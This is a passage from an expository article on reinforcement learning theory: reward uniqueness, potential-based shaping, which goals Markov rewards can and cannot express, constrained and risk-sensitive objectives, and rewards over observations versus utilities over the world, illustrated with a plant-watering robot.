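Now suppose that she has only one plant, that the state does not record whether it has been watered, and that a second watering is worth less to her than the first. If we represent her utility with a reward and a multiplier for each step, 10 + m × 10 must equal the utility of two waterings, so m must be less than 1. But the same multiplier would also reduce the penalty for a spill after the first watering, which she still minds as much as ever.

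| Value of a second watering | Multiplier it requires | Value this gives to a later spill | Value of a later spill to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| −3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −4 |

Only the first row is consistent. Any multiplier that reduces the value of a second watering also reduces the importance of everything else that comes later.

The problem also shows up in her preferences. Suppose a second watering is worth 4, and the robot can do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of a watering and a spill. Before the first watering, the gamble is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3, so she wants the robot to take it. After the first watering, it is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 4 = 0, so she is indifferent. The first watering has changed how she ranks the same two options, which violates memorylessness.

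The usual remedy is to record the first watering in the state. Pitis gives a general method for adding such facts. It treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after each. This method can produce infinitely many states even if the original model had only a few.

### Potential-based shaping

Doubling every reward leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change them. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the agent does best by never leaving. Adding a constant doesn't change preferences if all histories have the same length or if none of them end. Marklund and Van Roy use this fact in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) to show that subtracting the average reward from every step leaves preferences between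 endless histories unchanged.

A less obvious change has practical uses. A robot that earns nothing until it waters the plant may take a long time to learn what to do, so a designer might want to reward progress as well. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a way to do this without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and adds a bonus to the reward for each move from state s to state s′:

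new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a history of n steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

In the sum of the bonuses, γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), and the other intermediate terms cancel in the same way. Only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains of this telescoping sum. If the last state is terminal, we set its potential to 0, and if the task never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0 because γⁿ does. The bonuses therefore lower the return of every complete history by Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. Since the agent cannot change where it started, the ranking of policies stays the same.

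For example, suppose γ is 0.9, and watering the plant earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. The robot starts with nothing in its hands (potential 2), picks up the can (potential 5), carries it to the pot (potential 8) and pours.

| Step | Old reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the can | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Carries it to the pot | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
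| Pours | 10 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |

The old return was 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The new return is 2.5 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.81 × 2 = 6.1, which is lower by 2, the potential at the start. Suppose instead that the robot picks up the can, puts it back, picks it up again and then continues. The old return for this detour is 6.56. Putting the can back adds a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2, and the new return is 4.56, again lower by 2.

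Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 2.5 every time it picks up the can, with no penalty for putting the can back. A robot that goes straight to the plant gets 2.5 + 8.1 = 10.6. One that picks up the can and puts it back forever gets 2.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 13.2, so the best policy never waters the plant. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. Abel and Ho compare the problem to a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless slower times also count against her, she can collect endless rewards by alternating slower and faster runs.

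Ng and colleagues show that, unless we know more about the environment, rescaling the reward and adding bonuses of this form are the only changes guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal.

The designer can choose a potential that makes the new rewards look completely different from the old ones. Suppose each state's potential is the highest return available from it, which is 8.1 at the start, 9 with the can in hand and 10 at the pot. The new rewards then penalize mistakes instead of rewarding watering. Every step on the best route earns 0, and putting the can back earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

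Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another reason to regard these bonuses as hints rather than part of the goal. Many reinforcement learners store Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The bonuses therefore have the same effect as better initial estimates.

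### When do two rewards express the same goal?

According to the Markov reward theorem, the reward is unique up to scale, yet shaping changes it by more than scale and is still supposed to preserve the goal. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of comparisons.

The theorem assumes preferences between all lotteries over finite histories, including histories that stop partway through a task. The old and shaped rewards rank complete mornings the same way but rank some unfinished ones differently. For example, a history in which the robot picks up the can and then stops has a return of 0 under the old reward, as does the empty history, so an owner whose preferences match the old reward is indifferent between them. Under the shaped reward, the first history has a return of 2.5, so an owner whose preferences match that reward would prefer it to the empty history.

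Preferences from a single starting state can be enough to determine the reward if the owner also ranks unfinished histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that, under additivity, preferences between lotteries from one starting state determine all preferences between histories that can follow from it. For instance, the utility of carrying the can to the pot is the utility of picking it up and carrying it there, minus the utility of picking it up. A ranking of policies for a complete task lacks this information because it compares only what happens by the end.

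*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how far different kinds of information determine a reward function. The table combines some of its results with the Markov reward theorem. It leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur, since they don't affect any of these comparisons.

| What we know | Changes to the reward that fit the same information |
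|---|---|
| Which policies are optimal in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete histories | Positive scaling, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over all finite histories | Positive scaling only |

The condition on starting states matters if the robot sometimes begins in the kitchen and sometimes in the hall. Suppose the kitchen has a potential of 2 and the hall a potential of 5. Shaping then lowers the return of mornings that start in the kitchen by 2 and of those that start in the hall by 5. A kitchen morning with a return of 7 and a hall morning with a return of 8 would drop to 5 and 3, which reverses their order. The robot should still act the same way from either room, but the owner would now choose the kitchen morning over the hall morning.

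Knowing only the optimal policies narrows down the reward much less. If the robot can always pour without spilling, it should do so whether the penalty for a spill is 4 or 400, so the optimal policy is the same under both rewards. The difference matters if the robot gets a new can that spills 5% of the time. With a penalty of 4, the expected reward for watering is 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 9.8. With a penalty of 400, it is 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10, and the robot should leave the plant dry.

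Two reward functions can also give every policy the same expected return in one environment but not in another. Suppose a robot's reward for a pour is 10 if the carpet stays dry, which happens 80% of the time, and 6 otherwise. Changing the reward to 9.2 in both cases leaves every policy's expected return the same. But if the robot moves to a house where it spills half the time, the expected reward for a pour is 8 under the original function and still 9.2 under the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that changes of this kind can give an action any expected reward in the new environment, if the probabilities of its possible results differ from those in the old one.

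A reward can even give the best policy its true utility and still misrank other policies in the same environment. Pitis shows that for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward gives the true utility, from every state, of both the optimal policy and any single action followed by that policy. For the walker on the cliff, such a reward would still rank staying on the middle path above staying on the high one. This would not affect an agent that always found the optimal policy, but an agent that had to choose among worse policies might choose badly.

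Abel and Ho compare rewards to language. They liken potential-based shaping to turning an active sentence into a passive one, since it changes the form but keeps the meaning. They add that a list of rewards has no definite meaning until we fix a rule for combining them, just as words need a grammar. For example, rewards of 0 and then 10 are better than 8 and then 0 if we add them up, but worse if we use a discount factor of 0.7.

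The analogy also depends on which preferences count as a reward function's meaning. In their discussion of shaping, Abel and Ho treat the meaning as the optimal behaviour, while elsewhere they treat it as a preference ordering over policies. Multiplying the penalty for a spill by 100 can preserve the optimal behaviour but change the ordering. Even shaping can change the meaning for an owner who might switch the robot off halfway through the morning, because she may have to compare a robot that has picked up the can with one that has not moved.

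## Which goals cannot be expressed by rewarding single steps?

Markov rewards cannot express a goal if the right action at one step depends on an earlier step that the state does not record. Adding the missing information to the state solves many of these cases, but it does not help when a goal concerns the chances of different histories, such as a limit on the average number of spills.

### Three kinds of task

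Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate what a designer wants an agent to do from the question of whether a reward can convey it. They assume a finite environment, one starting state, a fixed discount factor, and policies that choose actions without randomness. The designer can then state a task in one of three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** All policies in the set must have the same expected return, and all others must have a lower one.
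- **A partial ordering of policies.** If the designer ranks one policy above another, it must have a higher expected return. If she calls them equally good, their expected returns must be equal.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions of a fixed length, and the returns must respect the designer's ranking. For example, she might want the agent either to get to the goal safely in under thirty steps or to make it to a subgoal in under twenty.

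Naming only the best policy would not specify how the other policies compare. In a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, an agent could walk straight into the fire or stay at the start forever. Neither is optimal, but most designers would consider walking into the fire much worse.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task there are instances that no Markov reward can express.

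### Two counterexamples

Their first counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. If the plant-watering robot never enters the cellar, two policies can act identically upstairs and differ only in whether they would switch on the cellar light. The robot collects the same rewards under both, so no reward function can make one policy acceptable and the other not.

This is a weak objection to rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that policies differ only in the histories they produce, and these two policies produce the same histories. If the owner cares about the cellar because somebody might carry the robot down there, the model of the environment should include that possibility. The two policies could then have different returns.

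The second counterexample is more serious. Suppose the robot waters a plant in the kitchen and then one in the hall, using a green or a red can for each. The owner wants it to use a different can for each plant so that pests don't spread, but she doesn't mind which plant gets which can. The state records the robot's location but not which can it used before. Let a and b be the rewards for using the green and the red can in the kitchen, and c and d the rewards for using them in the hall.

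| Can for the kitchen plant | Can for the hall plant | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | a + d | yes |
| Red | Green | b + c | yes |
| Green | Green | a + c | no |
| Red | Red | b + d | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, because their sum would then also be higher. Discounting multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row, so the two sums remain equal.

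The sums are equal because the choice of can does not affect where the robot goes next. But Abel and colleagues point out that the task still cannot be expressed, however the actions affect the next state. If both acceptable policies were optimal and reached both plants, either can would be an optimal choice for either plant, so using the same can for both would be optimal too. If one of the acceptable policies never reached the hall, its choice of can there would make no difference, so it would tie with an unacceptable policy.

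Another example is the goal that an agent on a grid always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it is. A Markov reward that depends only on the agent's position and action cannot express this goal.

Some tasks can be expressed only if acceptable policies may have different returns. Suppose the owner accepts everything except using the red can twice. If the three acceptable policies must have equal returns, then c = d and a = b, so the unacceptable policy has the same return as the others. But a reward of 1 for each use of the green can and 0 for each use of the red one gives the acceptable policies returns of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. Allowing unequal returns does not help the owner who wants different cans, because the argument about sums holds whether or not the acceptable policies have equal returns.

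### Pairs that the designer leaves unranked

Expected return gives every policy a number, so it ranks every pair of policies and cannot exactly match a partial ordering that leaves some pairs unranked. Abel and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which a reward must reproduce the designer's rankings but can rank all other pairs in any way.

For example, an owner might say only that using the green can twice is better than using the red can twice. A reward of 1 for each use of the green can respects this preference and gives equal returns to the two mixed policies, which use each can once. A reward of 3 for using the green can in the kitchen and 1 for using it in the hall also respects the preference, but it ranks green then red above red then green. The owner never said whether the mixed policies were equally good or one was better. Abel and colleagues describe the designer as indifferent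 between the policies in any pair she leaves out, but their conditions do not require those policies to have equal returns.

By this standard, leaving pairs unranked makes a task easier to express, because the reward only has to match one completion of the partial ordering. The ordering is inexpressible only if no Markov reward matches any of its completions. Two comparisons can be enough to make it inexpressible. Suppose the owner ranks green then red above green twice, ranks red then green above red twice, and leaves every other pair unranked. The first comparison requires d > c and the second requires c > d, so no Markov reward satisfies both.

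### Searching for a reward

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or prove that none exists. The algorithms rely on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Its expected return is then

the sum, over all states and actions, of ρ(s, a) × R(s, a).

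Each comparison between two policies is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Comparing every pair of policies would become impractical as the number of states grows. With three actions, there are 81 policies for four states and about 3.5 billion for twenty. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

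It is enough for every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy, because any policy can reach an optimal one through a series of single-state changes that each improve it. A series that starts from an acceptable policy can never leave the acceptable set, since it would have to move to a worse policy in the fringe, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must then pass through the fringe to reach the optimal one. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which makes it worse than every acceptable policy.

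The algorithms run in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Polynomial time is no longer guaranteed if the designer may use only a fixed set of reward values, such as 0 and 1. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with this restriction is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose a robot can press two buttons in a house with a kitchen and a hall. In one house, the first button keeps it in the same room and the second moves it to the other room. In another house, the effects are reversed. The designer wants the robot to press the first button in the kitchen and the second in the hall. In the first house, this policy takes the robot to the kitchen and keeps it there, so a reward for being in the kitchen works. In the second house,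 the same policy keeps it in the hall, so the reward would have to favor the hall. No reward that depends only on the room can therefore work in both houses. A reward for pressing the right button in each room would work here, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist even when rewards can depend on actions.

One experiment tested how common inexpressible tasks are by generating 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings. Most environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and most sets contained two policies. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to a few contrived cases. However, designers do not choose goals at random, so these results can't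 show how often a real goal would be inexpressible.

In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a four-by-three grid, with a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The designer accepted only two policies, both very cautious near the fire. Agents trained with a reward computed by the algorithm quickly learned one of these policies, while agents trained with the usual reward (+1 for the goal and −1 for the fire) learned slightly different behaviour. The results are averages over 50 runs of 250 episodes each.

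The computed reward had an advantage because the designer had to know which policies were acceptable before computing it. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as policies for a related reason. If the goal already specifies what to do in every state, the agent has little left to work out.

### Adding to the state

The owner who wants different cans prefers red in the hall after green in the kitchen, and green in the hall after red in the kitchen, so her preferences are not memoryless. If the state records which can the robot used in the kitchen, the designer can give a reward of 1 for using the other can in the hall and 0 for everything else. The two acceptable policies then have a return of 1, and the other two have a return of 0. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others showed in 2022 that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves this counterexample.

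The same approach works for many goals that depend on a total. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that should collect enough of something but not too much. If ω is the right amount, the utility of a history is −|ω − total|. If the owner wants exactly three waterings, the robot should receive +1 for each of the first three and −1 for each one after that, so the state has to include the number of waterings so far. Vamplew and colleagues call a state with such a record an augmented state.

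They also warn that reward shaping may no longer be safe with such a utility function. Without discounting, potential-based bonuses lower the total reward of every complete history by the potential of the starting state. If that potential is 2 and the robot applies its utility function to the shaped total, it will water five times instead of three, because five waterings now give a total of 3.

Augmented states can become very large, and Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards partly because a reward that depends on long histories is hard to learn.

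### Goals about averages and chances

Some goals remain inexpressible even if the reward may depend on the whole history. Suppose the owner wants as many waterings as possible, provided that the expected number of spills is at most ½ each morning. The robot has two methods:

- The careful method waters one plant and never spills.
- The fast method waters three plants and always spills once.

The owner prefers the careful method because the fast one breaks her limit. Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin, using the fast method on heads and the careful one on tails. This gives an average of two waterings and half a spill, which is within the limit, so she prefers the coin toss to always being careful. But independence requires that if she prefers the careful method to the fast one, she must also prefer always being careful to the coin toss. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same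 structure to show that constrained goals can violate independence.

A penalty for spills cannot replace the limit. If each watering adds 1 to the reward and each spill subtracts λ, the fast method yields 3 − λ and the careful one yields 1. The robot should always be fast if λ is below 2 and always be careful if λ is above 2. If λ is 2, every mixture of the two methods is equally good, including always being fast. So no value of λ makes the coin toss the only best policy. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing that such penalties cannot solve constrained problems in general.

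Recording the morning's spills in the state does not help either, because the limit also depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. If the owner instead limited the number of actual spills in a year, adding a running count of spills to the state would be enough.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem with thresholds. Suppose the owner wants at least a 90% chance that the plant gets water and does not care about any chance above that. If histories in which it gets water have value f₁, the others have value f₀, and p is the probability of watering, the expected value is

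p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀.

This must be equal at 90% and at 100%, so f₁ = f₀. But then a robot that never waters the plant is just as good.

Vamplew and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a utility function to uncertain rewards, and the distinction helps explain these failures. The first finds the utility of each possible total reward and then averages those utilities. The second averages the possible totals and then finds the utility of that average.

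Suppose the robot can water only one of two plants each morning, and the utility is the number of waterings received by the plant that gets fewer. If the robot tosses a coin to choose the plant, one plant gets nothing each morning, so the first way gives a utility of 0. Each plant gets half a watering on average, so the second way gives ½. Watering the same plant every time has a utility of 0 either way. Only the second way gives the robot a reason to toss a coin, and only the second violates independence, because it ranks a mixture of two equally good plans above both of them. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the first way when each episode matters separately, and the second when the average over many episodes matters.

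### Risk

Some attitudes to risk cause the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. We can rank policies by their average total minus three times the variance, which measures how spread out the totals are.

An agent that always chooses 1 has a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. An agent that chooses 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1, always has a total of 1, so its variance is 0 and its score is 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first number. Bowling and colleagues classify this as a failure of their axiom about time, and note that an augmented state can overcome it.

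An augmented state makes it possible to reward the best policy, but no reward matches the whole ranking. A certain total of 1 scores higher than a certain total of 0. An even chance of the two has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. This violates independence, which requires that replacing a total of 0 with a total of 1 half the time be an improvement.

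Caution about risk does not always cause this problem. The owner can avoid gambles and still satisfy independence if she maximises the average of a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Rewards for single steps can then express her goal, provided the state includes the total so far.

According to Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that Markov rewards cannot express a third group of goals, made up of some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. A modal task concerns what is possible, such as always being able to get back to the charger. A designer who knows the house can penalise every state from which there is no way back. But if someone locks a door, that will change which states those are, and the penalties will be wrong.

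### Vector rewards

A single reward can sometimes express several objectives. Bowling and colleagues mention a taxi that must balance safety, speed and energy use. If its owner would always trade a minute for the same amount of energy, and has a fixed rate for safety too, a weighted sum of the three is an ordinary reward. A single reward is not enough if she has no fixed rates, or if the rates depend on averages.

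A vector reward gives a separate number for each objective at each step. Vamplew and colleagues note that this provides only a partial ordering of policies until a utility function combines the numbers. If the designer does not know the user's utility function, the agent can learn a set of policies, each optimal for a different utility function, and let the user choose among them.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) also uses vector rewards, but sets a lower bound for each component and counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return meets every bound. For the robot with two cans, the reward could be (1, −1) for each use of the red can and (0, 0) for each use of the green can, with lower bounds of 1 and −1. The first bound requires at least one use of the red can and the second allows at most one, so only the two acceptable policies meet both.

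Miura's example is an endless task with two states and a discount factor of 0.9. One action earns (0, 0) and the other earns (1, −1), and the lower bounds on the two returns are 2 and −8. Always taking the first action gives (0, 0), which fails the first bound. Always taking the second gives (10, −10), which fails the second. If the agent alternates between the states, the two policies that take a different action in each state give about (5.3, −5.3) and (4.7, −4.7), and both meet the bounds.

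We can find out when this works in general by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state. One component and its bound then divide the space along a flat boundary.

- A single reward with a bound is enough if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies coincides with a mixture of unacceptable ones. This fails for the two cans. An even mixture of the acceptable policies uses each can half the time for each plant, and so does an even mixture of the unacceptable ones.
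- A vector reward is enough if and only if no unacceptable policy coincides with a mixture of acceptable ones.

Miura proves that the condition for vector rewards always holds if all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same coordinates as an unacceptable one. The reward never needs more components than there are unacceptable policies.

Policies that choose at random are harder to exclude. A robot that picks a can at random for each plant uses the red can once on average, so it meets both bounds. But half the time it uses the same can for both plants. If the owner considers this policy unacceptable, no vector reward can express the task, because the policy's expected rewards are always the average of those of the two acceptable policies. With an augmented state, a single reward could express the task.

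### A comparison of seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen ways to state an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express every policy ordering that the second can. The table describes five of the seventeen.

| Type of objective | How it evaluates a policy | A goal it cannot always express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected sum of rewards for single steps | Using a different can for each plant, if the state does not record the first can |
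| Reward machine | The same, but a finite memory determines which reward applies | Watering the plant eventually, however late |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement about the whole history is true | A strict ranking of three policies whose results are certain |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Doing well in the first hour of an endless task |
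| Function of the whole history | Expected value of that function | At least a 90% chance of success, with no credit for more |

Reward machines fail to express "eventually" because of discounting. Suppose the robot waters the plant with probability q on each step. If q is 0, it never waters the plant, but if q is above 0, however small, it eventually does with probability 1, so the owner considers all policies with q above 0 equally good. Discounted returns cannot change this abruptly, because a tiny change in a policy changes its return only slightly. An undiscounted sum of rewards, with a single reward of 1 for the first watering, would express the goal.

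A logical statement cannot express a strict ranking of three policies whose results are certain. The statement is either true or false for each policy, so each scores 1 or 0, and at least two must tie.

Some of the seventeen formalisms are more expressive than all of these, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones is practical to optimise in general. One of them requires a separate reward for every combination of a state, an action and a next state, or 500 rewards for ten states and five actions. Their results cover only policies that depend on the current state alone. All seventeen formalisms produce complete orderings, so none can leave two policies incomparable.

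### Optimal policies without rewards

An owner may have a best policy even if no reward function can express her preferences. Colaço Carr and colleagues study this for tasks of a fixed length, using preferences between lotteries over complete histories. They call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history that can occur. They already allow rewards to depend on the whole history, so adding information about the past to the state would not make the remaining goals expressible.

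Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose the morning is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy, and the robot finds out when it looks outside. If a lottery is certain to involve a sunny morning, the owner scores it by the expected number of times the robot pours water. Otherwise, the score is minus that number. These scores give the owner complete and transitive preferences over lotteries.

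Before the robot looks outside, the best plan is never to pour, even if the morning turns out to be sunny. Once it sees the sun, pouring is better. No policy can be best both before and after the robot looks, so none is optimal. This example adapts a proof by Colaço Carr and colleagues, which uses two observations and two actions.

They prove that an optimal policy does exist if the preferences are also consistent. This means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Under this condition, we can find an optimal policy by working backwards:

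1. At each history that is one step from the end, choose an action whose lottery is at least as good as the alternatives. There are finitely many actions and the preferences are complete, so such an action exists.
2. At each earlier history, compare the actions on the assumption that the robot will follow the choices already made.
3. By consistency, replacing one possible continuation with a better one never makes the whole lottery worse, so no other policy can do better.

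This procedure uses only comparisons and does not need any numbers. It also produces a policy that never randomises.

Consistency is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to remove a preference, but not reverse one. Suppose an owner treats any chance of a house fire as unacceptable. She ranks plans with no chance of fire by expected number of waterings, places all other plans below them, and ranks those only by their chance of fire. She prefers two waterings to one when neither plan risks a fire, but is indifferent between them when both carry the same 1% chance of fire. This violates independence, so no reward expresses her preferences, but she still has an optimal policy.

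An owner who puts the plant first and uses the carpet only to break ties satisfies independence but violates continuity. She has an optimal policy too. Suppose the robot has three methods:

| Method | Chance of watering | Chance of a spill | Return if a spill costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 95% | 30% | 0.947 |
| Gentle | 95% | 10% | 0.949 |
| Quick | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |

The owner rules out the quick method because it has a lower chance of watering, and chooses the gentle one because it spills less. A reward of 1 for watering and −0.01 for a spill puts the three methods in the same order. But a fourth method that had a 94.95% chance of watering and never spilled would have a return of 0.9495. The robot would choose it over the gentle method, although the owner would not. A smaller penalty would correct this case, and in a finite environment a small enough penalty always ranks the deterministic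 policies as she does. But any penalty, however small, ranks some lotteries differently from the way she does.

The optimal policy may also require more memory than the robot has. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, when preferences are consistent, an agent with limited memory can follow an optimal policy if and only if a single action is always optimal after all the histories of the same length that it cannot tell apart. The robot that forgets which can it used in the kitchen does not meet this condition, because red is best in the hall after green and green is best after red. It can still satisfy the owner by always using green in the kitchen and red in the hall. But if someone else waters the kitchen plant with the red can, the robot will use the red can again in the hall.

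## Are rewards defined over observations and utilities over the world?

The plant-watering robot gets a reward of 10 when the soil goes from dry to wet, but it sees the soil only through a camera, so a reward for wet soil can differ from a reward for a dark picture. Many writers on AI safety define a reward function as one that assigns a number to each history of actions and observations, and a utility function as one that assigns a number to a whole world, including what the agent never observes. Under these definitions, the agent receives rewards as it acts but never receives utility, and can only make worlds with high utility more likely.

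This is only one convention, and other authors use both words differently. But it raises the precise question of whether a goal about the world can be turned into rewards for histories. It can for tasks of a fixed length, if the reward includes the agent's probabilities, but sometimes can't for endless tasks.

### What the functions take as input

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the whole state, so rewarding what it observes is the same as rewarding how things are. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent receives only observations, and the reward usually depends on the hidden state. If the robot thinks the soil is 90% likely to be wet, and wet soil earns 10 and dry soil 0, its expected reward is 9. Because the reward can depend on things the agent never sees, the agent may have to plan without ever learning what it earned.

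AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn in any computable environment, treats reward as something the agent perceives. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines each percept as a pair of an observation and a reward. The robot would receive a picture and a number together, and the model does not require the number to depend on the soil. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function on histories, so the environment needs to send only observations.

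A "utility function" doesn't always concern the world either. The one that de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, studies takes an endless sequence of perceptions as its input. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, begins with utilities on histories and then proposes a way to make them depend on the world. The agent learns a model of its environment, and the model has hidden states. The utility of a history h is then an average over the sequences of hidden states, z, that might lie behind it:

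u(h) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | h) × u(h, z)

If wet soil has a utility of 1 and dry soil 0, and the model gives wet soil a probability of 0.9, the history has a utility of 0.9. The designer has to write this utility function before the agent has learned its model. She might describe wet soil with pictures or text, and the agent would look for something in its model that matches. Hibbard accepts that this is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

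| Framework | Name of the function | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | reward | the visible state and the action |
| Partially observable process | reward | usually the hidden state and the action |
| AIXI | reward | nothing further, since the number is part of the percept |
| de Blanc | utility | an endless sequence of perceptions |
| Hibbard | utility | the history and the hidden states of a learned model |

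### The agent's observations and the designer's

Bowling and colleagues name two kinds of goal, one for each reading of the word "received" in the reward hypothesis. A goal is subjective if the agent can work out the reward for itself, and objective if it belongs to a designer who has a separate stream of observations and sends the agent a reward. With an objective goal, the owner could put a moisture meter in the soil and send the robot a reward of 10 when the reading rises, even if the picture is too dark to show any change.

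Their theorem about Markov rewards applies in both cases, with the designer's histories in place of the agent's. In the objective case, they let the designer discount rewards before sending them. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the meter rises on the third step, the owner sends 8.1, and the robot only has to add up what it receives.

Despite its name, an objective goal still concerns observations. If the meter sticks, the owner's history is the same whether the soil is wet or dry, so no preference between her own histories can distinguish wet soil from dry. She can still care about the soil itself, but expressing that requires preferences between worlds.

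### Converting rewards and utilities in tasks of a fixed length

Suppose the agent will take exactly n steps. Every world contains one complete history of n steps, so we can group the worlds by history. The agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same group.

We can easily turn rewards into utilities by giving each world a utility equal to the sum of the rewards along its history. Partway through the task, the expected utility is the reward so far plus the expected future reward. The agent can no longer change the reward so far, so the same policies maximise expected utility and expected future reward.

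In the other direction, we choose any policy as a reference. For each history h, let V′(h) be the expected utility if the agent follows the reference policy from then on. The reward for the first step is V′ of the history after that step. The reward for each later step m is the change

R(hₘ) = V′(hₘ) − V′(hₘ₋₁).

This resembles the earlier reward for changes in the utility of a history, but it replaces a utility that depends on unseen facts with an expectation. After step m, the remaining rewards add up to V′(hₙ) − V′(hₘ). No choices are left after step n, so V′(hₙ) is the expected utility given the complete history, whichever policy produced it. The agent's expected future reward under a policy π is therefore its expected utility under π minus V′(hₘ). Since V′(hₘ) is the same for every π, the policies that maximise expected reward also maximise expected utility.

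For example, suppose the owner's utility is 1 if the soil is wet at the end of the morning and 0 if it is dry. The robot uses an old hose that works half the time, so the expected utility is 0.5. Then it takes a picture with a camera that is right nine times in ten. The probability that the soil is wet, given a dark picture, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A pale picture lowers the probability to 0.1. If the reference policy is to do nothing more, the reward for taking the picture is +0.4 when it is dark and −0.4 when it is pale.

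| Soil | Picture | Probability | Utility | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Dark | 45% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dry | Dark | 5% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wet | Pale | 5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dry | Pale | 45% | 0 | 0.1 |

The reward differs from the utility every morning. For example, when the soil is dry and the picture is dark, the robot gets a reward of 0.9, but the morning is worth nothing to the owner. Both columns still average 0.5, and their averages also match among mornings with the same picture.

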